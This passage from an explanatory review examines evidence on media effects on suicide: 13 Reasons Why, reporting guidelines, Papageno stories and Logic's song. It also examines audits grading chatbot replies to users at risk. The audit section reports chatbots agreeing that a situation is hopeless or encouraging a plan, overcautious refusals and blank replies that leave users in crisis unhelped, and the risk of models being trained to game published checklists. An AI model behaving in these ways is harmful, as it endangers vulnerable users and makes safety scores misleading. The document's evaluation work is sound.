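The shape of the trend makes much less difference to the April estimate. Romer estimates an extra 0.17 deaths per 100,000 boys, about a third of their average monthly rate before the release, which is close to the 35% that Bridge and colleagues found. Romer discounts the April rise because the figures were already up in March. If March was a month without exposure, something other than the series was raising them. Bridge's team treated March as a promotional month because Netflix began showing a trailer on 1 March.

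In November 2020, Bridge and three colleagues objected in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* that Romer had ignored both the trailers and the yearly cycle in suicides, and that he had reproduced their result for April. They also noted that a boy in the series attempts suicide, so male viewers could identify with a character of their own sex. Romer replied that month in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* that a trailer could hardly do as much harm as the series itself. Online discussion of the series took off only in April, and another study had found no noticeable increase in searches about suicide before 6 April.

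Romer is more persuasive about March. The trailer may have had an effect, but one as large as that of the series would be surprising. AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019) reported Netflix's statement that increases in suicide among girls in November 2016 and March 2017 came before the series. Monthly figures for young people evidently fluctuate for reasons nobody has identified.

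Romer's argument about girls is weaker than it first appears. Romer called the April rise in their suicide rate small, at 0.07 per 100,000, but their average rate was only 0.22, so this was also an increase of about a third. It could easily be due to chance. Romer suggested that the series might have protected some girls while harming others, which would hide part of the harm in national totals. That is possible, but Bridge's team was right that these death records contain no evidence of it.

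Romer's objection about the trend is also weaker against Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues. Their model used month-to-month and year-to-year changes, which lets its forecasts adjust when a trend speeds up, although according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's release they too failed to control for the trend. Their main analysis found an increase of 27% for females in April (interval 6% to 48%), although Romer wrote in his reply that they found no association. Only the check with transformed data fell short of statistical significance.

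Romer studied the question again in 2022, using weekly deaths from 2013 to 2018. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, adolescent suicides rise in spring and drop in summer, when schools are closed, and the apparent effect of the series disappears after accounting for these changes. Other researchers found the same seasonal pattern. *In-person schooling and youth suicide*, summarized on suicideinfo.ca, used American deaths from 1990 to 2019 and found that suicides among 12- to 18-year-olds were highest during the months of the school year.

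Romer gave a different explanation in 2020, saying that no seasonal cycle was visible in the monthly data after removing the trend. Both earlier teams had also adjusted for the time of year, so the weekly result overturns theirs only if their adjustments were too crude. This could be true of Bridge and colleagues, who modelled the seasons as smooth waves, because a pattern that follows school terms may change more abruptly.

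The claim that the series led to 195 deaths over nine months is the least secure in this dispute. The evidence for a rise in April is better because the rise appears under several models, but the rise in March and the seasonal pattern leave real doubt about how much of the April rise the series caused. More analysis of the same monthly death counts is unlikely to remove that doubt.

### Checking the forecast

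Emergency visits are hundreds of times more common than deaths among girls of this age, so a rise of 10% or 15% is much easier to detect in visits. Felton also designed the study to address criticisms of the earlier ones.

To deal with trends and seasons, Felton analysed differences instead of the counts themselves. If Y is the number of visits in month t, the model works with

(Y<sub>t</sub> − Y<sub>t−1</sub>) − (Y<sub>t−12</sub> − Y<sub>t−13</sub>).

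For April 2017, this is the change from March to April minus the same change in 2016. The subtraction removes any steady upward trend and any rise or fall that happens every April. The model also predicts more visits in April when the March figure is high, so whatever raised the March count is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the series.

Researchers who try many models on the same data and keep the one that fits best can also overestimate how accurate its forecasts are, because the model partly fits the noise. To avoid this, Felton compared types of model on national suicide deaths, which have trends and seasonal patterns similar to those of the emergency visits but different random variation. Felton then used only the type that performed best on the emergency visits, where an automatic procedure chose the details.

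The intervals come from a technique called conformal inference, which does not require the model to be correct. The researcher supposes an effect of, say, 500 visits and subtracts it from the April count. If the model's error for April is still unusual compared with its errors in other months, 500 is not a plausible effect. The interval contains all the effect sizes for which April's error is not unusual. This works only if April would have been like the other months without the release. Felton reports that the technique gave almost the same interval as the conventional method in this case.

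Felton then tested the procedure on 61 months before the release, forecasting each month using only earlier data. The 95% intervals should have missed about three of these months but missed seven, including August 2014, when Robin Williams died, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow. Even so, the forecast error for April 2017 was larger than for any of the 61 test months, and about three times their typical error. If April 2017 had been an ordinary month, it would have had about a 1.6% chance of having the largest error of all 62.

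Men and women aged 40 to 65 served as placebo groups because they were less likely to watch the series or to identify with a teenage girl. The same method showed almost no effect among them, which is evidence against any cause that would have raised self-harm at all ages. Felton found almost no effect among teenage boys either.

A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among girls with the change in another group, gave weaker support. Felton compared girls with boys, older women and older men. In each comparison, the difference in April 2017 was near the 95th percentile of the differences in earlier months, meaning that about one earlier month in 20 had a difference at least as large.

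The series explains the timing of the extra visits better than an error in the forecast's trend does. Visits were well above the forecast in April and May, then returned to it in June and July as online discussion of the series died away. A trend the model had missed would probably not have vanished in June. The increase was also short, which makes a nine-month effect on deaths less plausible, though deaths and visits need not follow the same course.

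Visits involving the method shown in the series made up an unusually large share of the total in April and May 2017, a match of method that the death records could not show. Of the 144 months from 2006 to 2017, April 2017 had the eighth-highest share and May the 21st. Neither rank is extraordinary alone, and the survey's sample of hospitals changes every year, which makes years harder to compare. But 2017 was the only year in which April and May were the two months with the highest shares.

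The number of injuries recorded as accidental did not fall, which it should have done if doctors who had heard about the series were recording more injuries as deliberate. Felton could not completely rule out that some girls who would have harmed themselves anyway became more willing to go to hospital.

Other hospital studies mostly found that visits rose, but they differ on who was affected. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series. One of them, by Le and colleagues, used the same national survey as Felton and found increases among both boys and girls aged 10 to 17. In the Canadian province of Ontario, Sinyor and colleagues found 6.4% more self-harm visits than expected, with the excess among females. A purely American cause would be unlikely to produce the Canadian increase.

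### When the method gives the wrong answer

One of the strongest warnings about interrupted time series comes from an experiment in which the true effect was known. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for access to public health insurance. Because the winners were chosen at random, researchers could measure the effect of the offer by comparing them with the losers. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, set aside this comparison group and estimated the effect only from how the outcome changed over time. Felton reports that the estimates were large and statistically significant but had the wrong sign, so researchers using this method would have confidently concluded that the insurance had the opposite of its real effect.

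A narrow confidence interval does not rule out this kind of error, because the interval reflects how well the model forecasts ordinary months, while the error comes from whatever made the months after the event different. Felton's placebo tests have the same limit. They show that the model usually predicted girls' visits reasonably well, but they cannot rule out that something else affected teenage girls in April 2017. Data on older adults would reveal another cause only if it affected them too.

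The Oregon result does not show how often the forecasting method fails, and Felton had several kinds of evidence besides the forecast. Another cause would have had to raise visits among girls but not older adults, start in April, end by June and favour the method shown in the series. Felton's "probably" is fair for emergency visits, though the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

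### Other fictional suicides

Evidence about fiction in general is much weaker than the pooled estimates suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only 12 studies good enough to include, six on suicide deaths and six on attempts. It rated two studies in each group at moderate risk of bias and the other eight at serious risk.

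The two better studies of deaths gave a pooled rate ratio of 1.18, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.27. Both concern *13 Reasons Why*. One is the 2019 American study. The other, by Sinyor and colleagues, found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in Ontario in the nine months after the release, an increase of 18%. The pooled ratio is therefore an estimate for one series in two neighbouring countries. The reviewers left out the papers by Bridge's team and Romer because those papers covered the same American deaths. Two of the reviewers had led the included studies, and one of them also helped rate the studies for bias.

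Adding the four studies at serious risk of bias leaves the ratio at 1.18 but widens the interval to between 1.00 and 1.40. Only one of those four found an association. It examined *Death of a Student*, a German television series that aired in 1981 and again in 1982. The other three include Kessler and Stipp's study of soap operas, which found no effect. The pattern of results also suggested that some studies with null findings had gone unpublished.

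The ratio for attempts was 1.33, with an interval from 0.84 to 2.09, so the true effect could be anything from a modest fall to a doubling. This ratio combines two studies. One covered a single children's hospital in Oklahoma after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, and the other covered 49 British emergency and psychiatric services after a 1996 episode of the hospital drama *Casualty*. Their results differed far more than chance would explain, so their average has little meaning.

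An earlier meta-analysis by Ferguson found no evidence of contagion from fiction. It combined laboratory experiments with studies of national deaths, and its outcomes included symptoms of depression as well as suicides, so it contradicts the later result less directly than it seems to. The two reviews do not settle whether *13 Reasons Why* was typical of dramas about suicide or unusually harmful.

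### Viewers who finished and viewers who stopped

Surveys can record who watched the series, which national statistics don't. Arendt, Romer and colleagues surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 ten days before the second season's release in 2018 and again about a month after it. They could see how much of the season each person had watched and how that person had changed.

People who watched the whole season had a lower risk of suicide afterwards than those who watched none of it, and were more willing to help someone in crisis. People who stopped partway had a higher risk. Guinovart and colleagues report differences between students and non-students, and non-students who finished the season also got worse on some measures. Romer interpreted the main pattern as a Papageno effect in some viewers and a Werther effect in others.

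The second survey helps because researchers can account for how people were doing at the start, but it does not solve the problem that viewers decide for themselves whether to continue. Suppose 200 people begin a season that has no effect on anyone, and 40 of them have a bad month for unrelated reasons. Half of those 40 stop watching because they can't face it, and 20 of the other 160 also stop. Half of the people who stopped have then had a bad month, compared with one in eight of those who finished and one in five similar people who never watched. The season would wrongly appear to harm the people who stopped and protect those who finished.

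Arendt and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, but this does not prove that selection produced them. A distressing episode might well upset vulnerable viewers and also make them stop watching. The survey cannot distinguish viewers who were upset by the series from those who were already getting worse.

Surveys without a comparison group are even harder to interpret, because the results depend on whom the researchers ask. Zimerman and colleagues used Facebook to recruit more than 21,000 young people who had watched the whole first season. Among those with previous suicidal thoughts, 59% said the thoughts had decreased after watching and 17% said they had increased. Hong and colleagues surveyed young people who had come to a psychiatric emergency department with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of those who had seen the series, 51% believed it had raised their risk. The Facebook survey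 was likely to attract people who enjoyed the series, and the emergency department survey covered only people in crisis, so neither shows how the average viewer responded.

A randomized trial could avoid these problems. Uhls, Felt and colleagues (2021) attempted one in *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of "13 Reasons Why"*, randomly assigning 263 teenagers to watch the third season or not. Only 157 completed both surveys, and a third of those had not followed their instructions. The researchers then regrouped participants by what they had actually watched, so the comparison again depended on participants' own choices. Viewers talked about suicide with friends more often than non-viewers did. But the trial provides little evidence about risk, because for safety the team excluded anyone who had seriously considered suicide, and the third season was mainly about sexual assault.

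### The effect of a release is not the effect of watching

Felton's 14% is an estimate of the release's effect on the number of visits by all American girls aged 10 to 19, whether or not they watched the series. A girl might harm herself after seeing it, and a friend who had never seen it might then do the same. Others might come across only the discussion on social media. The national figure includes the release's effects on all of them.

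For the same reason, nobody can calculate a viewer's risk from the 14%. If half of all girls had watched, viewers and non-viewers had started with equal risk, and the series had affected only viewers, then viewers' rate of emergency visits would have risen by 28%. The rise among viewers would have been smaller if part of the increase had occurred among girls who had not watched. Some viewers may also have become safer, in which case the risk to other viewers rose by more than the average.

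Complete viewing records would help, but girls who never watched could still have been affected through their friends, so researchers could not use them to determine what would have happened without the series. A study of a new chatbot's launch would face the same problem if users talked to other people about what it had told them.

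## Guidelines for reporting suicide, and their use to grade chatbots

If news about suicide can lead to more deaths, better reporting should prevent some of them. Suicide prevention groups have written guidelines for journalists on that assumption since at least the 1980s, and researchers now grade chatbots' replies against similar rules. Checking whether a news story or a chatbot's reply follows the rules is much easier than checking whether it made anyone safer.

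### The Vienna subway

Vienna opened the first parts of its subway in 1978. Suicides on the subway rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines in which it asked papers to print only short reports of suicides, or none, and discussed them with the press. According to Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, the press agreed after these talks to stop reporting individual suicides. In 1988 it reported no subway suicides.

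Subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck also counted attempts in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, and found that suicides and attempts together fell by more than 80% from the first half of the year to the second.

These percentages come from very few deaths. *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations* reports 185 suicides and 107 attempts between 1979 and 2009, or about three suicides every six months. A fall of 75% could mean eight deaths in one half of a year and two in the next. If each of those ten deaths were equally likely to happen in either half, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one year in nine. Chance alone is a poor explanation here because the numbers stayed low in the following years, but that doesn't show that the guidelines were responsible.

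The Association acted because suicides had reached a peak, and numbers tend to fall after a peak even without intervention, an effect called regression to the mean. Subway suicides had been rarer before 1984, so several years of low numbers could also have followed if the cluster had ended by itself. The best evidence that the guidelines worked is that suicides fell abruptly just when the coverage changed, after about three years of high numbers.

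It is not certain how much the coverage changed. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr point out in *News for life* that Etzersdorfer and Sonneck relied on their own unsystematic observations of the press. Sonneck did survey reports of suicide in the two largest Austrian dailies for *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, and concluded that any influence the reports had was substantial only for particular methods.

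### Suicides across Austria

In 2007 Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck tested whether the guidelines had reduced suicides nationwide. Using an interrupted time series of annual totals, they estimated that Austria had 81 fewer suicides a year after 1987 (95% interval 13 to 149). They also divided the country into three areas by how many people read the cooperating newspapers. Most of the reduction came from the area where those papers had the most readers.

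The regional comparison is the strongest part of the study, because a national cause, such as better treatment for depression, should have lowered suicides in all three areas. *A Dose-Response Relationship Between Imitational Suicides and Newspaper Distribution*, an earlier Austrian study by Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck, found the same relationship with an increase in suicides. In the three weeks after the country's largest paper gave heavy coverage to a celebrity's suicide, suicides by the same method increased, and the paper's reach explained 40% of the variation in that change between regions. But regions where a newspaper sells well may differ from others in ways that also affect suicide.

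The estimate of 81 is hard to reconcile with the account of the Vienna subway. The subway averaged about six suicides a year, so nearly all of the national reduction would have to come from other methods, although Sonneck had concluded that the media influenced only particular methods. Austria's suicide rate also changed direction in 1987, from a slow rise to a decline that lasted for many years. A model designed to detect a sudden drop can show one when a trend has only changed direction, because the later years are lower than the old trend would predict. Other policies may have helped keep the rate falling, such as a 1997 restriction on access to one means of suicide, which a 2007 study in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* evaluated.

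### Evaluations in other countries

The most detailed later evaluation took place in Germany in 2019. Arendt and his colleagues invited 63 newsrooms to take a short online training course, built around a video in which an expert explained how to report suicide, and 22 took part. The team then coded 4,015 articles about suicide published from December 2018 to March 2020. About half gave the method or the location, which the team counted as harmful.

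The number of harmful articles fell by about half after each of two rounds of training. But before the first round it had been rising by 0.5% a day, enough to more than double in six months, so the first drop took it most of the way back to its starting level. The drop was no greater in the trained newsrooms than in the 41 that had declined the course, which suggests that the training did not cause it.

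Arendt and colleagues did notice a difference on days with a burst of harmful articles. The trained newsrooms accounted for four of the 13 bursts before the training and four of the 19 after it. The paper reports a P value of 0.019 for this change, but the researchers used a test for paired observations, and these observations aren't paired. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to check whether a share has changed, gives about 0.68, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

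The team also compared suicides in the five German states where local newsrooms had taken part with suicides in the other 11. They estimated that the training had prevented about 17 deaths in a year, but said they were very cautious about the figure. Their caution is justified, because they also found that the gap between the two groups of states widened by 32 suicides a month, or more than 380 a year. A video shown in 22 newsrooms could hardly have caused that, so the states were probably diverging for other reasons.

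South Korea introduced guidelines in 2004 and revised them in September 2013. *Shifting attitudes toward suicide over time* cites research that found no significant Werther effect between 2013 and 2017, but found that the effect returned from 2018. It attributes the return partly to journalists, whose compliance with the guidelines fell from 26.6% in 2013 to 6.9% in 2015. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because compliance had already fallen more than two years before the effect returned. The lack of a significant effect before 2018 is also weak evidence that there was none, because a handful of celebrity deaths can easily be too few to detect an effect of ordinary size, as Fu and Chan's results showed.

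Journalists have changed some habits more readily than others. Arendt and colleagues describe a European study in which front-page stories, sensational headlines and pictures became rarer after guidelines came out, but newspapers kept reporting the method and location. In Australia, reports gave fewer of these details over six years. American newspapers improved at first, but sensational headlines and speculation about causes later returned. *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* used 988 articles from 12 Canadian publications and found that reporting improved after national guidelines appeared in 2009.

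*A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism* (Mestas, 2023) has the longest record, with 14,638 coded articles spanning a century, and found a strong increase in low-quality reporting. Large amounts of such reporting predicted a rise in the suicide rate from one year to the next, but annual figures cannot show that the articles caused the rise.

On this evidence, the Viennese agreement probably prevented some deaths. But that was one cluster of suicides in one city, and an agreement to stop reporting suicides is a much stronger measure than advice on how to word the reports. The German and South Korean evaluations add little support for the advice.

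### What the guidelines ask for

Guidelines differ between countries but overlap a great deal. The table combines South Korea's nine principles from 2013, which *Fidelity assessment of the suicide reporting guidelines in Korean newspapers* lists in full, with the advice in the German course. "Outcome evidence" means that researchers have compared numbers of suicides, however imperfectly.

| What the guidelines ask journalists to do | What supports it |
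|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Outcome evidence: suicides by a celebrity's method rose by 30% after reports that named it |
| Report fewer suicides | Mixed outcome evidence: Vienna supports it, but studies of the amount of coverage disagree |
| Leave out the location | Outcome evidence from one city, where papers stopped reporting the deaths altogether |
| Tell stories of people who coped with a crisis | Some outcome evidence, mostly associations |
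| Avoid sensational language and the word "suicide" | Expert judgement |
| Avoid romanticizing suicide | Expert judgement |
| Avoid using a suicide to raise a social issue | Expert judgement |
| Describe the consequences of suicide | Expert judgement |
| Give accurate information about prevention | Expert judgement, at least for news reports |
| Take special care online | Expert judgement |
| Respect the bereaved family | An ethical duty, whether or not it prevents deaths |

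Even the first item has only indirect support, because the studies behind the 30% figure compared deaths before and after the reports, rather than comparing reports that named the method with similar ones that left it out. The items that rest on expert judgement may still be right, but they are hard to test separately because newspapers that adopt guidelines usually change several things at once.

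### How auditors grade chatbots

Only part of this list applies to a chatbot, which is usually replying to someone rather than reporting a death. The guidelines on withholding details of methods, not romanticizing suicide and giving information about help still apply. In a typical audit, researchers send a chatbot prepared messages and grade its replies. Auditors also add items from clinical practice, such as recognizing that a user is at risk and calming the situation. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers, 20 of which were only audits.

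McBain, who led the survey of young Americans described earlier, also led one of the best-known audits, which appeared in August 2025. Clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such studies, all three chatbots declined to answer the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the lowest-risk ones. They were inconsistent at the levels in between.

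The audit recorded whether a chatbot answered directly, but a direct answer isn't always worse. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer OpenAI models and with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Ash gave direct answers 11% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 54% of the time. The paper's abstract includes these figures among rates of "enabling or harmful content". Yet one of the medium-risk questions is from a person with suicidal thoughts asking for advice, and a direct answer may be what that person needs. Ash also answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions directly, compared with 100% for GPT-5. If a good chatbot matches its reply to the risk, Ash was too guarded on those questions.

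*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) used a much more detailed test. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote users' messages for 718 short conversations and revised a checklist of about ten items for each one, with weights for the items that mattered most. A panel of three language models then graded each reply against its checklist. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted items, and the median model met 71.4%. Most models did very well at avoiding harmful content and moralizing, but much worse at calming the situation (a median of 46%) and directing users to suitable help (70%).

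When a model met every item for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one item about help 35.3% of the time. The researchers read 200 of those conversations and found that in most of them the model had given incomplete or overly general help, rather than no help. Of the 200, 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service.

The scores also depend on choices that have little to do with safety. Longer replies tend to meet more items. The model with the longest replies, a median of 747 words compared with 320 for a typical model, ranked first. Adjusting for length moved it down to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line takes words, but someone in a crisis may not read such a long reply. Every checklist also included an item on safety disclaimers, because the software that drafted the checklists worked from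 a fixed list of topics. Clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had met that item.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested products as the public uses them, including the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. In 960 conversations of 20 turns each, a language model played six characters who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model flagged harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless or encouraging a plan. More than three-quarters of the conversations with each version of the companion apps had at least five flags, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

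In that study, Grok 4.3 recognized the user's risk in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations had five or more harmful flags. An audit that graded only recognition would have rated it highly. The exact percentages are uncertain, because six outside experts checked the definitions of the flags but not how the judging model applied them to the transcripts. Liao and colleagues also warn that a conversation without harmful flags did not necessarily give the user adequate support.

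The two tests gave different estimates of how common harmful replies are, partly because they covered different products. DistressBench included neither companion apps nor Grok. Its conversations also had at most five user messages, and chatbots may behave differently as a conversation goes on.

Prepared messages may also give a misleading picture of ordinary use. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A language model searched them for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed the conversations that it had flagged but Ash's own safety system had missed. They found three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent after which the user received no crisis information, and no such failures in cases of suicide risk. This failure rate is far lower than in the tests, but the comparison isn't fair, because the tests left out the separate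 safety system that real users have. The psychologists also didn't see cases that both the safety system and the language model had missed. Success in this study means only that crisis information appeared, and nobody recorded what the user did afterwards.

### Compliance as a surrogate

A surrogate outcome is one that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or easier to observe. The audits use compliance with a checklist as a surrogate for a lower risk of self-harm. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm, and they found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

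A chatbot's reply can meet every item in the guidelines and leave the user's risk unchanged. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). A chatbot that gives these people the number meets the guidelines, but they still won't call. Suppose an update raises the share of at-risk users who receive a crisis number from 60% to 90%, and one in 20 recipients calls. The update then produces 15 more callers for every 1,000 at-risk users. Whether it prevents any self-harm depends on what the crisis line does for those 15 people.

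A reply can also omit a recommended item and still help. Someone who isn't given a crisis line number, but decides during the conversation to wake a flatmate and talk, may be safer than someone who gets the number and stays alone. Following a rule can even do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation may amount to abandoning the user in a crisis. A test that counts refusals as successes would pass that response, and would also pass a blank reply. One system in DistressBench returned blank replies in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning suicide.

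Recognizing risk is a particularly incomplete measure of prevention, because most people at high risk do not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in every hundred high-risk people die by suicide over a couple of years. A chatbot could correctly identify all hundred as high-risk without preventing any of those deaths.

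Research on media coverage supports withholding the method more strongly than any other item on the checklist. General-purpose chatbots already score well on avoiding harmful content, so they could raise their totals mainly by improving on items such as calming the user and choosing the right service. These items are sensible, but they come from clinicians' experience of helping people in person or by phone, and nobody has shown how much difference they make when a chatbot does them.

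Comparing users who got good replies with users who got bad ones would not validate reply quality as a surrogate for self-harm outcomes. Kelly and colleagues found that chatbots perform worst when users describe their risk ambiguously. People who state a plan outright may therefore get better replies, and they are probably in more danger. Users who got good replies could then harm themselves more often than those who got bad ones, even if the good replies helped.

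To avoid this, researchers would have to vary the replies for reasons unrelated to each user's risk. They could randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot with different audit scores and compare their later suicidal thoughts and self-harm. One trial would test only one change, so before relying on the score in general, researchers would need several trials in which larger improvements in the score went with larger reductions in harm. They would also need to check whether versions with equal scores led to equal outcomes. If outcomes differed, something outside the checklist would be affecting users, such as whether they stopped confiding in friends. Suicidal thoughts are also a surrogate for deaths, although a much closer one than a checklist.

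### The case for acting now

Auditors have good reasons not to wait for such trials. Millions of people confide in chatbots, and a company may replace a model before anyone can finish studying its users. Saltz and Leibowicz add that each company is working out its own rules largely in isolation, even though experts already agree on some practices, such as giving people crisis resources. Liao and colleagues note that regulators can run an audit without a company's cooperation. Improvement also looks feasible, since the best model in DistressBench met 74.6% of the weighted items on calming the situation, compared with a median of 46%.

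This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Most users lose very little when a chatbot withholds details of methods, and the media research suggests that withholding them prevents deaths. Users also lose little when it mentions a crisis line, provided that the conversation can continue. But refusing to discuss suicide, or ending the conversation when a user brings it up, could drive away people who have told nobody else. Companies should test rules like these on a random share of users before applying them to everyone.

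Companies can also train their models to pass published checklists, which would raise scores whether or not users were any safer. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private and do not license the benchmark for training. These precautions make cheating harder, but even if a model met every item without cheating, it would still be unclear whether meeting those items reduces self-harm.

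## Stories of coping and the song that named a helpline

Guidelines recommend that journalists tell stories of people who came through a suicidal crisis, on the assumption that the Papageno effect is real. The best evidence for it comes from small experiments that can't measure deaths, and the studies that do are much harder to interpret.

### Austrian newspapers in 2005

The effect got its name from *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010), a study of articles on suicide from Austria's 11 largest national newspapers in the first half of 2005. The researchers removed articles that used "suicide" as a metaphor, concerned suicide bombings or mentioned suicide only in passing, which left 497. Coders recorded whether each article had features described as harmful or helpful in reporting guidelines. The researchers then used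 latent class analysis to group articles that tended to share the same features.

Nearly three-quarters of the articles fell into a group that mostly reported particular suicides. One smaller group contained research and statistics, and another contained expert opinion and news of prevention programmes. The researchers called the remaining group, about 9% of the total, "mastery of crisis". Its articles were mostly about people who had considered suicide without attempting it. One was about the singer Tom Jones, who had thought about suicide before his first hit.

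For each article, the researchers compared suicides in the area where the newspaper was widely read during the week starting on publication day with those in an earlier week. They skipped the seven days before publication because television might already have reported the story. The weekly suicide rate fell by an average of 0.08 per 100,000 after "mastery of crisis" articles, but rose by an average of 0.04 across all articles. The correlation between this type of article and the change in suicides was −0.11, so the type of article explains only about 1% of the variation.

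This is weak evidence on its own. It is an ecological association, so nobody knows whether anyone at risk read the articles. The P value of 0.014 is also too small, because the researchers treated the 490 articles as independent even though all of them appeared in the same 26 weeks and many were therefore matched to the same deaths.

The same analysis found that suicides rose after articles that gave contact details for a support service, but few people would conclude that printing a helpline's number causes suicides. Newspapers may print such details when suicides are already worrying people, and the researchers noted that articles with expert advice often contained sensational material too. If factors like these explain the rise, something other than the articles could also explain why suicides fell after stories of coping.

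The researchers also reported that suicide rates changed more where many people read the newspaper than elsewhere, but chance could explain this difference even if the articles had no effect. The researchers compared the size of the changes regardless of direction, and rates fluctuate more in small populations. At Austria's usual rate of about 0.3 suicides per 100,000 people a week, chance alone would produce an average change of about 0.2 in a market of a million people and 0.08 in the rest of the country, close to the 0.22 and 0.09 that the researchers found.

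### Logic's song

On 28 April 2017 the American rapper Logic released the song "1-800-273-8255", named after the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now 988. Its narrator calls the line and tells the counsellor that he doesn't want to live. In the video, a young man bullied for being gay also calls the line, and his life improves.

Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255"*, studied the song with an interrupted time series of daily calls and deaths from 2010 to 2018. To decide when the song might have had an effect, they plotted Twitter posts that mentioned both Logic and the title, and judged by eye when each burst of attention began and ended. They had planned to combine the song's release with Logic's performances at the MTV Video Music Awards and the Grammys, but they found two more events in the plot.

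| Event | Days of attention | Tweets | Extra calls | Change in suicides (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song's release, April 2017 | 3 | 3,454 | 618 | −33 (−77 to 11) |
| Video's release, August 2017 | 5 | 5,080 | 301 | +37 (−24 to 98) |
| MTV awards, August 2017 | 28 | 37,060 | 10,215 | −150 (−364 to 63) |
| News about the extra calls, October 2017 | 3 | 2,401 | 476 | +35 (−9 to 80) |
| Grammys, January 2018 | 3 | 5,649 | 759 | −30 (−75 to 14) |
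| Three planned events together | 34 | 46,163 | 9,915 | −245 (−453 to −36) |

The last row comes from a model with the same daily effect throughout the 34 days, so it isn't the sum of the separate estimates. Calls were 6.9% above the expected number (interval 4.6% to 9.2%), and suicides were 5.5% below it (0.8% to 10.1%).

The rise in calls is convincing. It was clear after each of the three main events and largest after the MTV awards, when attention to the song lasted longest. The fall in suicides is much less certain. No single event had a clear effect on deaths, and when the researchers combined all five, the association with suicides was no longer statistically significant. It was reasonable to give priority to the analysis they had planned. But the video shows the story of recovery most fully and drew more tweets than the song's release, so it is hard to see why it should be given less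 weight.

The estimate also depends on how the model adjusted for other events. The singer Chester Bennington died by suicide on 20 July 2017, and the researchers allowed for an effect lasting 60 days, which covers most of the period after the MTV awards. If the model overestimated the harm his death caused in September, it would also have overestimated the benefit of the song. Without the adjustments for celebrity deaths, *13 Reasons Why* and suicide prevention week, the estimate falls from 245 fewer suicides to about 212, so most of the effect remains.

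The researchers had no daily figures by age or sex, so they couldn't check whether deaths fell most among young people, who are over-represented in the MTV audience. A match between the audience and the people affected strengthened the studies of celebrities and of *13 Reasons Why*. Several of the researchers worked for the organization that runs the Lifeline, and others had received money from it for related work.

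### Whether the calls could explain the deaths

It is implausible that the extra calls explain the whole fall in suicides, because one in every 40 would have to have prevented a death within those 34 days. Even if every extra call came from a different person at high risk, Litman's estimate of three or four deaths per hundred such people in two years would imply about 350 deaths among the callers, or about 16 in 34 days if the deaths were evenly spread. Risk is probably highest around the time of a call, so the 34-day figure could be several times larger. But many callers are not at high risk, and no crisis line prevents every death. The calls might account for a few dozen fewer suicides, close to the lower end of the interval.

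Most of a fall of 245 would therefore need another explanation. Some listeners may have confided in a relative or a friend. In the video, love and talking with his family do much to help the young man recover. Others may have felt less hopeless without doing anything that researchers could count. A commentator cited in Medical Xpress' *Hip Hop song linked to a reduction in suicides in the US* (2021) welcomed the findings but said researchers still needed to work out how the song might have had its effect.

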